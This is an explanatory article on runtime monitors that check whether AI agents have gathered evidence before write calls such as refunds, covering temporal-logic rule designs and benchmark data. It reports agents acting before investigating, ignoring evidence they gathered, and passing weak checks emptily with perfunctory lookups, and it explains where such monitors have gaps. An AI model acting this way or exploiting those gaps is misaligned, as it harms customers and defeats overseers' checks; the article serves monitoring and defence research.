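# Runtime checks that AI agents gather evidence before acting, and how agents might pass them emptily

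## What is a runtime precondition check on an agent's action?

A runtime precondition check tests whether an AI agent has gathered the required evidence before it takes an action with consequences, such as issuing a refund, deleting a record or deploying code. A program outside the agent reads the log of what the agent has done so far and allows the action only if the log contains that evidence. The check combines two older ideas from computer science, the precondition and the runtime monitor, but applies them to a new kind of software, language models, whose behavior nobody can predict by reading their code.

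### Agents, tool calls and traces

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are external functions it can call by writing a request in a fixed format, and by running it in a loop. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes the prevailing loop, ReAct. The model writes a thought and then requests an action, which is known as a tool call. The surrounding program runs the action and adds the result to the model's context, and the cycle repeats until the model decides it has finished. The model chooses the tools, their arguments and the order of the calls as it goes.

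Some tool calls, known as read calls, only return information, such as the details of a charge or the refund policy. A write call changes something outside the agent, for example by issuing a refund, and a mistaken one can be hard to undo.

A run leaves behind a trace, the time-ordered record of what happened. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results in the trace, but not the model's internal reasoning. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace more formally as a finite sequence of events, each with a type, a timestamp, a payload and a hash. The hash is a short fingerprint that depends on the event and on the previous event's hash, so editing an old entry breaks every hash that follows. This protects the record against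 tampering but doesn't ensure that an entry was true when it was recorded.

### The refund of charge C2

Suppose a customer asks an agent to refund charge C2, saying that it duplicates an earlier charge, C1. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show what an agent must establish before it acts: that C2 is a duplicate, that it is currently eligible for a refund, and that its amount is as stated.

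An agent could handle this refund in at least three ways. In one run, it looks up both charges, confirms that C2 repeats C1, checks that C2 is still eligible, and refunds $49.99. In another, it looks up only C1, sees $49.99 there, and refunds C2 for the same amount. In a third, it takes the customer's word and issues the refund immediately. If C2 is an eligible duplicate of $49.99, all three runs end with the same correct refund and account balance, so someone who inspects only the outcome will find nothing wrong with any of them.

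The trace tells them apart. Lin and colleagues hold that a fact can be true in the agent's environment without the agent having established it, and they explicitly rule out the lookup of C1 as evidence about the amount of C2, even when the two figures match. Their criterion is short. Write R(a) for the set of facts that an action *a* requires. Then

Supported(a) ⟺ for every r in R(a), the agent has established r before a.

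An agent can establish a fact from the task description or an earlier result, and it may gather the facts in any workable order. An evidence precondition turns this criterion into a rule on a write call. For example, the refund of C2 may run only if the trace already contains the specified evidence about C2. Lin and colleagues apply the criterion after runs end, to score them in SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases.

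### Where preconditions come from

Preconditions began as a way to prove programs correct. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if the statement P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes, if it finishes. P is the precondition. For the refund, P would be "C2 is an eligible duplicate charge of $49.99", Q would be the refund, and R would be "the customer has back exactly what the company overcharged". Hoare credited the approach to Robert Floyd, who had applied it to flowcharts.

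The notation is useful when programs have more than one step. By Hoare's rule of composition, if Q₁ leads from P to an intermediate condition, and Q₂ leads from that condition to R, then running Q₁ and then Q₂ leads from P to R. A programmer can chain such steps through a whole program without running it. This relies on the claim that opens Hoare's paper, that one can in principle deduce from a program's text alone every consequence of executing it.

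*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) uses preconditions to divide responsibility between pieces of code, as a commercial contract does between a client and a supplier. In its example, a client in Paris hires a courier. The client must pay 100 francs and hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures no more than 2 metres in any dimension. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with a package that is too big, too heavy or unpaid for. In software, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the supplier is the routine. Each routine has a written precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the routine must satisfy. If a call breaks the precondition, the bug is in the caller.

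Meyer argued that a routine should not check its own precondition in its body, because redundant checks make software more complicated, which causes bugs. The caller must guarantee the condition, but it doesn't have to test it before a call if the preceding step already ensures it. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, could monitor preconditions while a program ran, but mainly as an aid to debugging.

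### When the caller is a language model

Agents disrupt this division of labour. To guarantee a condition without testing it, the caller's author must be able to reason from the caller's text. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) points out that an agent's "program" has no single text. It is spread across prompts, tools, memories, policies and plans, some of which the agent may rewrite while it runs. A prompt that tells the model to verify every charge before refunding it makes verification more likely, perhaps much more likely, but does not guarantee it.

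An analyst can still find some problems before an agent runs. Barke and Murali give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to issue refunds for returned goods when none of its tools can report whether the goods have arrived. That gap is visible in advance because no trace could contain the evidence. But when the evidence is obtainable, only the run will show whether the agent obtained it, so a runtime check has to look for it at every write call. This is close to the defensive programming Meyer wanted to abolish, though Meyer allowed that it might be the only reasonable approach where callers and routines had no precise contract to rely on.

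Two of Meyer's asides matter more for agents than they did for Eiffel. The first is that when several processes share a queue, a caller may confirm that the queue has room and then find it full because another process has since added to it. Similarly, a human colleague could refund C2 between the agent's lookup and the agent's refund. The second is Meyer's description of a full contract as one "between honest parties". Eiffel's preconditions were designed to catch programmers' mistakes, not to handle a caller that might adapt to the check.

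### Watching one run

The methods for such tests come from runtime verification, which *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. The field's central object is the monitor, "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". A monitor can work online, while the system runs, or offline, on recordings. Engineers usually generate monitors from rules in temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events.

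Proof in Hoare's sense covers every possible run of a program. So does model checking, an automatic method that searches all the possible behaviours of a model of the system. Runtime verification checks only whether the trace of one run belongs to the set of acceptable traces. This is usually easier, and it requires no model of the system, which is why Leucker and Schallhart recommend it for black boxes. A language model is among the most opaque systems software engineers have had to deal with. However, a runtime check that finds one refund acceptable does not guarantee that the next one will be.

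Testing also examines individual runs, but a tester chooses the inputs beforehand and normally stops before the product is released. A monitor observes runs on whatever inputs the system receives. Leucker and Schallhart describe monitoring as a form of passive testing, and as "testing forever" when the monitor stays in the finished product.

Afoud and Wu reject the simpler approach of asking the model whether it has checked, citing earlier findings that models correct themselves poorly without outside feedback and judge with a bias. They use the word "verification" only for a verdict that comes from a separate component and that the agent cannot overrule. Ng and colleagues make a related distinction between hard and soft evidence. Evidence is hard if a deterministic procedure can accept or reject it without access to the agent's internal state, and soft if its force depends on trusting what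 the model wrote. The billing system's entry for C2 can serve as hard evidence, while the agent's sentence "I have confirmed that C2 is a duplicate" is soft. Afoud and Wu warn, however, that a deterministic check will always pass an error that its condition fails to express.

### Recording a violation and blocking it

In the strict sense, runtime verification only detects violations. Leucker and Schallhart are clear that the monitor does not intervene, and that any response needs an additional mechanism. Enforcement means using the monitor's verdict to allow or block the tool call, so that a refund without the required evidence never reaches the payment system.

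Barke and Murali sketch an example. An agent handling order 4821 looks up the order, consults the return policy and then tries to issue a refund of 127. The rule requires the returned item to have arrived, but the order record lists it as not yet shipped. The monitor blocks the call, which prevents the refund and shows the agent what is missing. The agent then changes its plan and requests confirmation of the return.

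Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. At least one rule fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks, and also on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). They consider that false-alarm rate acceptable for selecting runs for human review but too high for blocking actions. A false alarm in review takes a reviewer some minutes, whereas a false block leaves a customer without a legitimate refund. They also acknowledge that replaying recorded runs cannot show how an agent would adapt to enforcement, because no agent is running.

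### "Is this allowed?" and "Has this been established?"

Most existing guards on agents enforce permissions. Kekatos and colleagues list typical rules, such as denying transfers above a certain amount, restricting the agent to an approved set of tools, and asking the user before any deletion. A guard can usually check these using the pending call and, at most, a flag from earlier in the session. Checking an evidence precondition instead requires examining the agent's history. A $49.99 refund of C2 may be well within the agent's authority but still unsupported because the agent never looked at C2. Conversely, an agent may have done all the research but lack the authority to act on it. The two kinds of rule can take a similar form. To enforce "A manager must approve first", the monitor also has to search the trace, but it is looking for a permission.

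Ng and colleagues want a "runtime contract" to include both kinds of safeguard, blocking dangerous actions and requiring proof of good ones. The system around the model checks for this proof at the end of a task, and doesn't accept the work as complete until, for instance, a test suite has passed. That is too late for a refund, because the money has already gone. An evidence precondition requires the proof before the write call.

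The cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call an action epistemic if its primary function is to improve the actor's thinking or information, and pragmatic if its primary function is to bring the actor closer to a physical goal. They studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player fits falling shapes together. A player will sometimes push a shape to the left and then bring it straight back. The shape ends up in the same column, but the player may have learned something worth more than the lost time. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, apply the distinction to language-model agents. Looking up C2 is the epistemic action and refunding it is the pragmatic one. An evidence precondition is meant to ensure that the lookup comes first.

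A read call is not always an epistemic action. Kirsh and Maglio define their terms by an action's purpose, while "read" and "write" describe only what a call does to the outside world. Liu and colleagues observe that an action's purpose is not visible in its surface form, and they conclude that a list of tool calls is not enough for an audit. If an agent looks up C2 only because the monitor will otherwise block the refund, the lookup is arguably pragmatic by Kirsh and Maglio's definition, since it is a step towards getting the refund through. Yet its entry in the trace is identical to the one a careful investigator would leave. Lin and colleagues accept that their own method has the same limit, because the trace shows what information was available and what the agent did but does not establish what the model relied on.

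Suppose the lookup shows that C2 is a separate purchase, and the agent refunds it anyway. A monitor that requires only a prior lookup of C2 will allow the refund. The agent has passed the check emptily, because it gathered the required evidence but that evidence does not support the refund. How much stronger would the check have to be to prevent this?

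## How often do agents act before they have the evidence?

How strong a check needs to be depends partly on what agents do without one. The most detailed measurements come from SafeActBench, which Lin and colleagues published in October 2026. They looked at runs in which the agent had one write call to make and attempted it. In 37.0% to 66.9% of those runs, depending on the model and the software around it, the agent first attempted the call before finishing the required investigation.

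### How SafeActBench scores a run

The benchmark's 656 cases come from six fields: customer service, engineering, law and finance, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. Each case that involves acting or investigating has a hidden list of facts the agent must establish. The agent sees only the task and its tools, so it has to work out what to look up. A correct run typically takes about six specific lookups, and the longest takes 17.

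A record called the Evidence Ledger links each fact to the call that returned it and to the object it describes. A deterministic program then scores the trace by replaying it and applying the Supported(a) criterion from the refund example, without using a language model.

In 86 cases, the agent only judges a proposed action by answering allow, block or defer. In 175, the agent should investigate and then change nothing. Another 131 need exactly one write call. The remaining 264 need several, and a later call may depend on the result of an earlier one. For example, a notice to the customer may have to include the reference number that the refund call returned.

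These results depend on the hidden lists being right, because an unnecessary requirement would make a sensible agent look careless. Two annotators reviewed 120 cases, at first without seeing the lists, and agreed with each other on 93% of their judgements about whether a requirement was necessary. Reviewers also examined 300 actions from the models' runs and disagreed with the evaluator about five of them.

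### Good judgement, incomplete investigation

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses, which are the programs that run a model's loop and carry out its tool calls. The first harness was the one associated with the model's family, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the second was a plain ReAct loop built with the Inspect toolkit.

| Model and harness | Correct static judgements | Stopped before finishing the investigation | Acted before finishing the investigation | Succeeded after finishing it |
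|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7% | 34.9% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 96.5% | 37.1% | 43.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5% | 29.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 94.2% | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 35.4% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 83.7% | 25.7% | 39.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9% | 21.7% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
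| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 94.2% | 28.0% | 37.0% | 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7% | 62.9% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 77.9% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 93.2% |

The figures for stopping early come from cases where the right choice was to take no action. The figures for acting early and for success after a full investigation come from the single-action cases, and count only runs in which the agent tried to act. The measure of early action treats an agent that made five of six lookups the same as one that made none.

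Most of the agents were much better at judging an action than at preparing one. To check whether the static cases were just easier, Lin and colleagues gave three configurations the same 100 single-action cases in two forms. When the agents were given the full evidence and a proposed action, they judged it correctly 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to find the evidence and construct the action themselves, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of cases. Every proposed action in this comparison was valid, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100%. However, the same agents rejected all 24 invalid actions they were given separately.

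A second comparison used equal numbers of actions to allow, block and defer. The agent still had to find the evidence, but it started with a concrete action to assess. The gaps were smaller, possibly because this made it easier for the agent to work out what to look up. Static judgement was ahead by 5 to 22 points in five of the six configurations with complete data and behind by 10 in the sixth. Both extreme results came with badly formatted answers.

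In nine of the ten configurations, agents that finished investigating before they acted succeeded 93.2% to 100% of the time, as the last column of the table shows. Evidence preconditions wouldn't necessarily bring the same success in the other cases, because the agents completed these investigations unaided and these cases may have been easier. Acting was also right in these cases, so we can't tell from them whether an agent heeds evidence against acting. Lin and colleagues examined that separately by withholding or altering decisive records.

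Agents can also fail by stopping early. An agent that makes no write call does no damage and gives a monitor of write calls nothing to block, but it can leave a customer without a refund. In ZCode, GLM-5.2 failed 66% of the single-action runs by acting early. In Inspect that fell to 29%, but the share of runs in which it took no action rose from 1% to 37%, so the total failure rate barely changed. A check that only stops early actions could also replace one failure with the other.

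### Evidence missing and evidence ignored

An agent can also gather the right evidence and then act against it. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two problems in failed runs of GPT-5-mini, 30 from AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications such as email and shopping, and 30 from ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. It calls a failure "incomplete" if the agent never obtained the information it needed, and "overlooked" if the information was already in the trace and the agent's action contradicted it.

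On AppWorld, 11 failures were classed as incomplete and 10 as overlooked. On ALFWorld, 8 were classed as incomplete and 20 as overlooked. The rest had other causes, such as faulty reasoning.

Only the incomplete failures come from acting before gathering the evidence. If the agent has not looked up C2, a rule that requires the lookup blocks the refund until it does. The same rule does not stop an agent that already knows C2 is a separate purchase and refunds it anyway, because another lookup would only return information the agent has already ignored. To prevent that refund, a check has to compare the content of the evidence with the action, or get the agent to reconsider. Jiang and colleagues tried this with a second agent that reviews each write call.

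Even some incomplete failures would escape a rule attached to a single write call. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to delete a payment card from every application. The agent deletes it from one and assumes that no other application has it stored. The agent may have enough evidence for that deletion but lacks evidence that the job is finished, so the rule would have to apply to the call that declares the task complete.

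The ALFWorld split probably exaggerates how often agents ignore evidence. A script assigned the labels by matching text, and it labelled a failure as overlooked evidence whenever the agent had seen enough of the target objects but had not picked them up, treated them or put them in the right place. An agent that ran out of steps while holding the right object would get this label, even though it had not acted against any evidence. The nearly even split on AppWorld is more informative, but it comes from one language model's judgement of the main cause of each of 30 failures.

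*HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work under long policy documents, shows the same two problems. In some failed runs, the agent retrieved every fact it needed but ignored the result. In others, it skipped the check and carried on as if the check had passed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often the problem is one of order. It replays runs from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, against formal rules. The agents in these runs had no guard and made 33 write calls that the policy would have denied. Of these, 17 broke a rule about timing or order, 14 broke a rule about the current state of the system, and 3 broke an outright prohibition; one call broke two kinds of rule.

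### Near misses

Jiang and colleagues examined runs that failed, but an agent can also skip a check and succeed. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and mentions having booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without looking up the booking time. If the customer told the truth, the cancellation is correct and nothing appears wrong.

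τ²-bench cannot detect this from its usual score, which depends largely on whether the database at the end of a run matches a reference copy. A read call leaves the database unchanged, so a run with the lookup and a run without it can end in exactly the same state. *Soteria* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two reservations without the required check on whether the flights had already been flown. The run received full credit.

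To find near misses, Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard, a program that turns a written policy into a guard function for each write call. The guard for a cancellation, for instance, fetches the reservation and compares its booking time with the clock. They took finished traces and replayed the guard for each write call. Whenever the guard needed to read something, they searched the earlier part of the trace for that read call or for any other that would have supplied the same information. If RO(g) is the set of read calls that could supply what a guard g needs, then for a write call w in a run that ended correctly,

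NearMiss(w) ⟺ for some guard g of w, no call in RO(g) occurs before w.

A near miss resembles the negation of Supported(a), but the test for it is more lenient. It checks only whether the trace contains a suitable read call, not whether the agent acted in line with the result, so a run in which the agent reads the reservation and ignores it is not counted as a near miss.

The team ran six models 200 times each on airline tasks. Depending on the model, 8.4% to 17.3% of the runs that contained a write call reached the right final state with a required check missing. That is only 8 to 17 runs per model, too few to rank the models with much confidence.

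The result also depends heavily on the program that searches the trace. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex for the same job missed read calls in the trace, and would have given rates of 17% for one agent and 20% for the other. The main results use Claude's code.

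Agents most often skipped the flight-status check, which the policy requires before they move a customer to a new flight. The researchers added the tool for this check because the benchmark lacked one, so the original tasks were not designed around it. Agents also failed to confirm that a payment method was still on the customer's account. They seemed to rely on the one recorded in the original booking, which might no longer be valid.

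The problem persists in newer models. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) applied a version of the measure to GPT 5.4. In successful runs without a guard, 25.4% of the model's write calls on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks lacked at least one required read. Rabinovich and colleagues counted runs rather than calls, so their figures are not directly comparable with these.

The measured rate for telecom was zero, but only because the test could not represent much of the evidence those tasks need, such as whether the customer is travelling. The researchers therefore wrote out the required steps by hand, including diagnosis, consent and a final check. Of 79 telecom runs with the right outcome, 28 followed every step.

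### Is a correct outcome enough?

If the customer did book that morning, the cancellation was correct and skipping the lookup did no harm in that run. Lookups also take time and cost money, and not every skipped step matters.

Some broader measures of compliance mix serious omissions with trivial ones. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) scored 424 runs from τ²-bench against rules drawn from the agents' own instructions. In one run that earned a perfect τ²-bench score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrieved the customer's reservations before cancelling two of them. Its violations included writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call and remarking that the new itinerary "makes more sense". It also failed to confirm the cancellations afterwards, which is more serious but is not acting without evidence.

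Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) report in *Beyond Task Completion* that 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, contain some violation. They used GPT-5 as the judge and counted false statements to customers as violations. Neither study reports how often evidence was missing.

Near misses matter because their correct outcomes depended on the customer's honesty rather than the agent's care. If an agent skips the lookup in a share s of requests, and the customer's claim is false in a share q of those, the agent will make a wrong write call in s × q of all requests. If every customer in a test is honest, q is zero and the final-state score is the same whether the agent skips no lookups or all of them. With s at 20% and q at 5%, 1% of requests go wrong, and q may well rise once customers learn that nobody checks. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a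 clinic's booking assistant whose customer claims to be a "Gold member", a status that affects the price. Nearly all the agents they tried accepted the claim without looking it up.

The researchers' own data complicate this argument, because they found no clear relationship between near misses and policy violations. If both came from the same careless habit, models with more of one should have more of the other. Yet GPT5-chat had the highest near-miss rate and the lowest rate of violations, at 12% of runs. Six models are too few to settle the question, and violations have causes other than skipped checks. Still, near-miss rates have not yet been shown to predict harm.

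The objection matters little in practice for a runtime check, though. When an agent proposes a real refund, there is no outcome to inspect yet, and the company has no correct final state defined in advance, as there is in τ²-bench. The monitor has to decide from the trace and the proposed call.

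## How does a monitor decide whether the evidence has been gathered?

A monitor translates each tool call into a short standard record, updates a few stored values and checks whether they satisfy a logical rule. The decision doesn't require a language model. Researchers had worked out the core algorithm by 2002. Recent designs for agents differ mainly in what they store and in how much of a call their rules can refer to.

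### From a proposed call to a verdict

The monitor sits between the agent and its tools, so it receives each call before the call runs. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor that enforces parts of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The monitor labels the new event, adds it to a working trace and evaluates the rules on that trace. It then forwards the call, blocks it, or removes data that the call should not carry and checks again.

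If the monitor blocks a call, it has to remove the call from the working trace. Otherwise a rule such as "confirm a refund to the customer only after issuing it" would count a refund that never happened. Kahani and colleagues therefore apply the rules to a trace of accepted calls and keep a separate audit trace that also includes the blocked calls and the verdicts on them. A call can also run without returning a result. *LEANGUARD* records a reservation before the tool starts, so an agent that sees a timeout cannot simply issue the same refund again.

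A monitor has to label calls because the same action can take many forms. A lookup may be a dedicated tool call, a shell command or one field of a larger request. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces every call to an event with four parts: an action, its arguments by name, a status (success or error) and a limited record of the output. In the refund example, the lookup of charge C1 would have the action "lookup", the argument charge = C1, the status "success" and an output that includes $49.99. Rules refer only to these parts, so whoever writes them does not have to anticipate every form a lookup can take.

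Sometimes the monitor lacks the data to evaluate a rule. Suppose a refund may run only if the charge has not already been refunded, and the billing record has no status field. A program that treats the missing field as "not refunded" would allow the call. *LEANGUARD* treats a condition it could not evaluate as an error rather than as false, and blocks the call if there is any such error.

When *LEANGUARD* blocks an agent, it can also return the names of the failed rules and a plain-language hint about what to do next, such as asking the customer for confirmation. The hint only restates the failed rule, and the proofs behind the system do not cover its wording.

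### "Once" and "since"

Most of these rules use past-time temporal logic, which adds a few operators about earlier events to ordinary logic. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), define the two that matter most here:

- "Once F" is true if F is true now or was true at any earlier point in the trace.
- "F since G" is true if G was true at some point and F has been true at every point after that, up to now.

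With "once", the simplest evidence precondition for a refund is:

always (refund → once lookup)

"Always" tells the monitor to test the part in brackets at every event. The arrow means "only if" here: a refund may occur only if a lookup has occurred. The rule is weak because any lookup will do, including one of a different charge. A stronger rule carries data:

always, for every charge c: refund(c) → once lookup(c)

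Now only a lookup of C2 can justify a refund of C2.

Neither rule lets evidence lapse. If a human colleague refunds C2 after the agent has looked it up, "once lookup(C2)" is still true. "Since" can express the missing condition:

always, for every charge c: refund(c) → (no change to c) since lookup(c)

The colleague's refund makes the right-hand side false, and the agent has to look up C2 again. But this works only if the refund enters the trace, so the monitor would need to receive events from the billing system as well as from the agent.

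### One bit for each condition

A monitor could search the whole trace at every call, but Havelund and Roşu showed that this is unnecessary. The value of "once lookup" depends only on its previous value and on the current event. Let pᵢ be 1 if event i is a lookup and 0 if it is not. Let bᵢ be the value of "once lookup" after event i, starting from b₀ = 0. Then

bᵢ = bᵢ₋₁ or pᵢ.

The bit switches to 1 at the first lookup and stays there. "F since G" needs only a slightly longer update:

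sᵢ = gᵢ or (fᵢ and sᵢ₋₁),

where fᵢ and gᵢ are the values of F and G at event i. A new G sets the bit, and it survives only as long as F holds.

The full algorithm breaks a rule into its parts and evaluates them from smallest to largest. The weak refund rule has four parts: "refund", "lookup", "once lookup" and the whole implication. Havelund and Roşu store one bit for each part at the current event and one at the previous event, so this rule needs eight bits however long the trace gets. The time per event depends on the size of the rule but not on the length of the trace.

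Suppose an agent proposes the five calls below, in this order. Both rules start with their bits at 0.

| Event | Proposed call | Bit for "once lookup" | Weak rule | Bit for "once lookup(C2)" | Data-carrying rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund(C2) | 0 | block | 0 | block |
| 2 | lookup(C1) | 1 | allow | 0 | allow |
| 3 | refund(C2) | 1 | allow | 0 | block |
| 4 | lookup(C2) | 1 | allow | 1 | allow |
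| 5 | refund(C2) | 1 | allow | 1 | allow |

At event 1, the agent has only the customer's claim, and both rules block the refund. The rules disagree at event 3. The lookup of C1 has set the weak rule's only bit, so that rule allows a refund of C2. The data-carrying rule keeps a separate bit for each charge, and the bit for C2 is still 0, so it blocks the refund. By event 5, the agent has looked up C2, and both rules allow the refund. The table shows whether each rule would allow each proposal in a fixed list. If a company enforced only the weak rule, the refund would be issued at event 3, and the agent might never look up C2.

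Separate bits take up memory. According to *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties*, a monitor needs a fixed amount of memory for a rule without data, but may have to store more and more values for a rule with data as the trace grows. Havelund, Peled and Ulus, in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, address this with binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store large sets. The problem is small for a customer-service agent, since one conversation usually involves a handful of charges. It would matter more for a monitor that followed every refund at a large company for months.

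### Four designs

The data-carrying rule still accepts a lookup that failed, or one that showed C2 to be a separate purchase. Whether a monitor can do better depends on what it treats as evidence. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks calls as the model generates them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which turns rules into small state machines. VIGIL passes rules to a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that keeps a store of accepted facts.

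| Design | How it reaches a verdict | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | Advances a state machine at each event | An event that makes a yes-or-no test true |
| VIGIL | Asks a solver whether the trace contradicts the rule | An earlier event with matching values |
| Agent-C | Asks a solver before it releases a generated call | An earlier event with suitable inputs and outputs, or a direct query of the tools' data |
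| ToolGate | Tests a precondition on stored facts | An entry in the store |

### Events that move a state machine

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads events. The rule "no refund before an approval" needs three states: waiting, open and failed. While the machine is waiting, an approval moves it to open and a refund moves it to failed. The current state does the same job as the bit for "once". *Agentproof* (2026) finds that all 15 practical agent policies in its evaluation fit small automata like this one. The sample is small, but it suggests that common rules about order don't need elaborate logic.

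ContrAgent's automata read the results of yes-or-no tests, which Xiao and colleagues call interaction predicates. A predicate can test whether the agent called a tool, whether a result matches a text pattern, or whether an amount stays under a limit. In their refund example, the contract requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and caps refunds at $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after the approval, the amount test is false, the contract fails permanently, and ContrAgent blocks the refund before it runs.

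Each contract has a guarantee, which is what the agent must do, and an assumption, which is what its environment must supply. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service provides valid authorization data and guarantee that refunds stay within the authorized limit. Separating the two helps an operator see whether the agent or the service was at fault. ContrAgent blocks an event that permanently violates either the assumption or the guarantee.

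The automata themselves have no equivalent of "for every charge c", but a contract can tie an approval to a particular refund by storing a value from one event and comparing a later argument with it. The refund example omits this comparison, so it is a weak rule with a spending cap, and an approval meant for C1 would also allow a refund of C2.

ContrAgent keeps the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied and simplifies it after each event, instead of building the automata in full. The computation required therefore doesn't grow with the trace. Xiao and colleagues note that this method can report a violation late, because a formula may become impossible to satisfy before the simplification reduces it to "false". The delay shouldn't affect a plain precondition, which becomes false as soon as the agent proposes the forbidden call, but it could affect contracts that combine several obligations.

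### Rules that compare values

VIGIL states the data-carrying rule directly. A variable x appears in both halves of the rule, and only events with the same value can match. In Li and colleagues' notation, with "prec" for precedence, the refund rule would be roughly:

prec(refund and charge = x, lookup and status = success and charge = x)

VIGIL expands this into a condition on every event e in the trace. If e is a refund, some earlier event must be a successful lookup with the same charge. In the table above, the only lookup before event 3 has charge = C1, so the recorded facts contradict the condition on event 3. The solver reports this contradiction and returns a smallest set of conditions that conflict with the facts, which here identifies the refund as the call to block.

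The values are all known by this point, so the solver has little left to work out. It is useful mainly because it shows precisely what went wrong. A simpler program that stored one bit for each charge would reach the same verdict on this rule.

Li and colleagues use a recorded run from a driving task to show why the shared variable matters. The agent had to find moving objects in dashcam video. It estimated the camera's motion, used the estimate to produce masks of the moving objects, and validated the final masks. This satisfied a rule that required validation before the agent handed over its output. But a second rule required the agent to validate certain intermediate results, including the motion estimate, before using them. The agent never validated the estimate, and validating the masks did not satisfy the second rule because the masks were a different object.

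VIGIL treats the trace as complete, so any lookup that is not recorded is taken not to have happened. Under its formal semantics, an absent action matches nothing, so a refund with no lookup breaks a rule that requires one. In the prototype, however, a language model drafts the rules from written specifications and may use only actions and values that appear in the run. The prototype sets aside clauses that it cannot connect to the run and reports them as unsupported. If it set aside "look up the charge first" because no lookup had occurred, it would drop the rule in the case the rule was meant to catch.

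Agent-C's events include the tool, its input, its output and selected data from the tools just before the call. Its main operator for evidence is Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂). In words, whenever the agent calls tool P and condition φ₁ holds, it must already have called tool P′ in a way that satisfies φ₂. Formally, for a call at time t,

(toolₜ = P and φ₁) → there is some t′ < t with toolₜ′ = P′ and φ₂.

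The second condition can refer to the output of the earlier call. In one of Kamath and colleagues' retail rules, an agent may open an order only after it has looked up the customer by email. The lookup must have succeeded and returned the customer who owns the order. A similar condition on refunds could require the lookup of C2 to have returned "eligible".

Agent-C also intervenes earlier than the other designs. With an open-weight model, it checks the type of each argument as the model writes a tool call. When the call is complete, a solver checks it and the trace against the rules. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and has the model try again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C requests a whole new call. If the attempts run out, it adds an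 error message with the likely reasons to the model's prompt.

A rule can also restrict where a value comes from. *Soteria* includes a rule that a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. This is stricter than requiring only the lookup, because an agent might look up C2 and still copy the amount from C1. It is also harder to check. ContrAgent, for example, traces untrusted data by searching tool outputs for the same value. That search would not show which charge an amount came from if both were $49.99.

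### Facts held in a store

ToolGate applies Hoare's notation to tools. Each tool t has a contract {P} t {Q}, where P is a condition on a store of trusted facts and Q is a condition on the tool's result. Each entry in the store has a key, a value and a type. For the refund of C2, P could require the entries "C2 is eligible" and "C2 amount = 49.99".

After a lookup, ToolGate tests the result against Q and adds it to the store only if it passes. It discards empty or malformed results. A result of "not eligible" can pass Q and enter the store, but it will not satisfy the refund's precondition, so making the right lookup is not enough to permit the refund.

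ToolGate applies the precondition when the system selects a tool. A ranking model first gives each candidate tool a probability. ToolGate then sets the probability to zero for every tool whose precondition fails and rescales the rest, so the system cannot choose the refund tool until the store contains the required facts.

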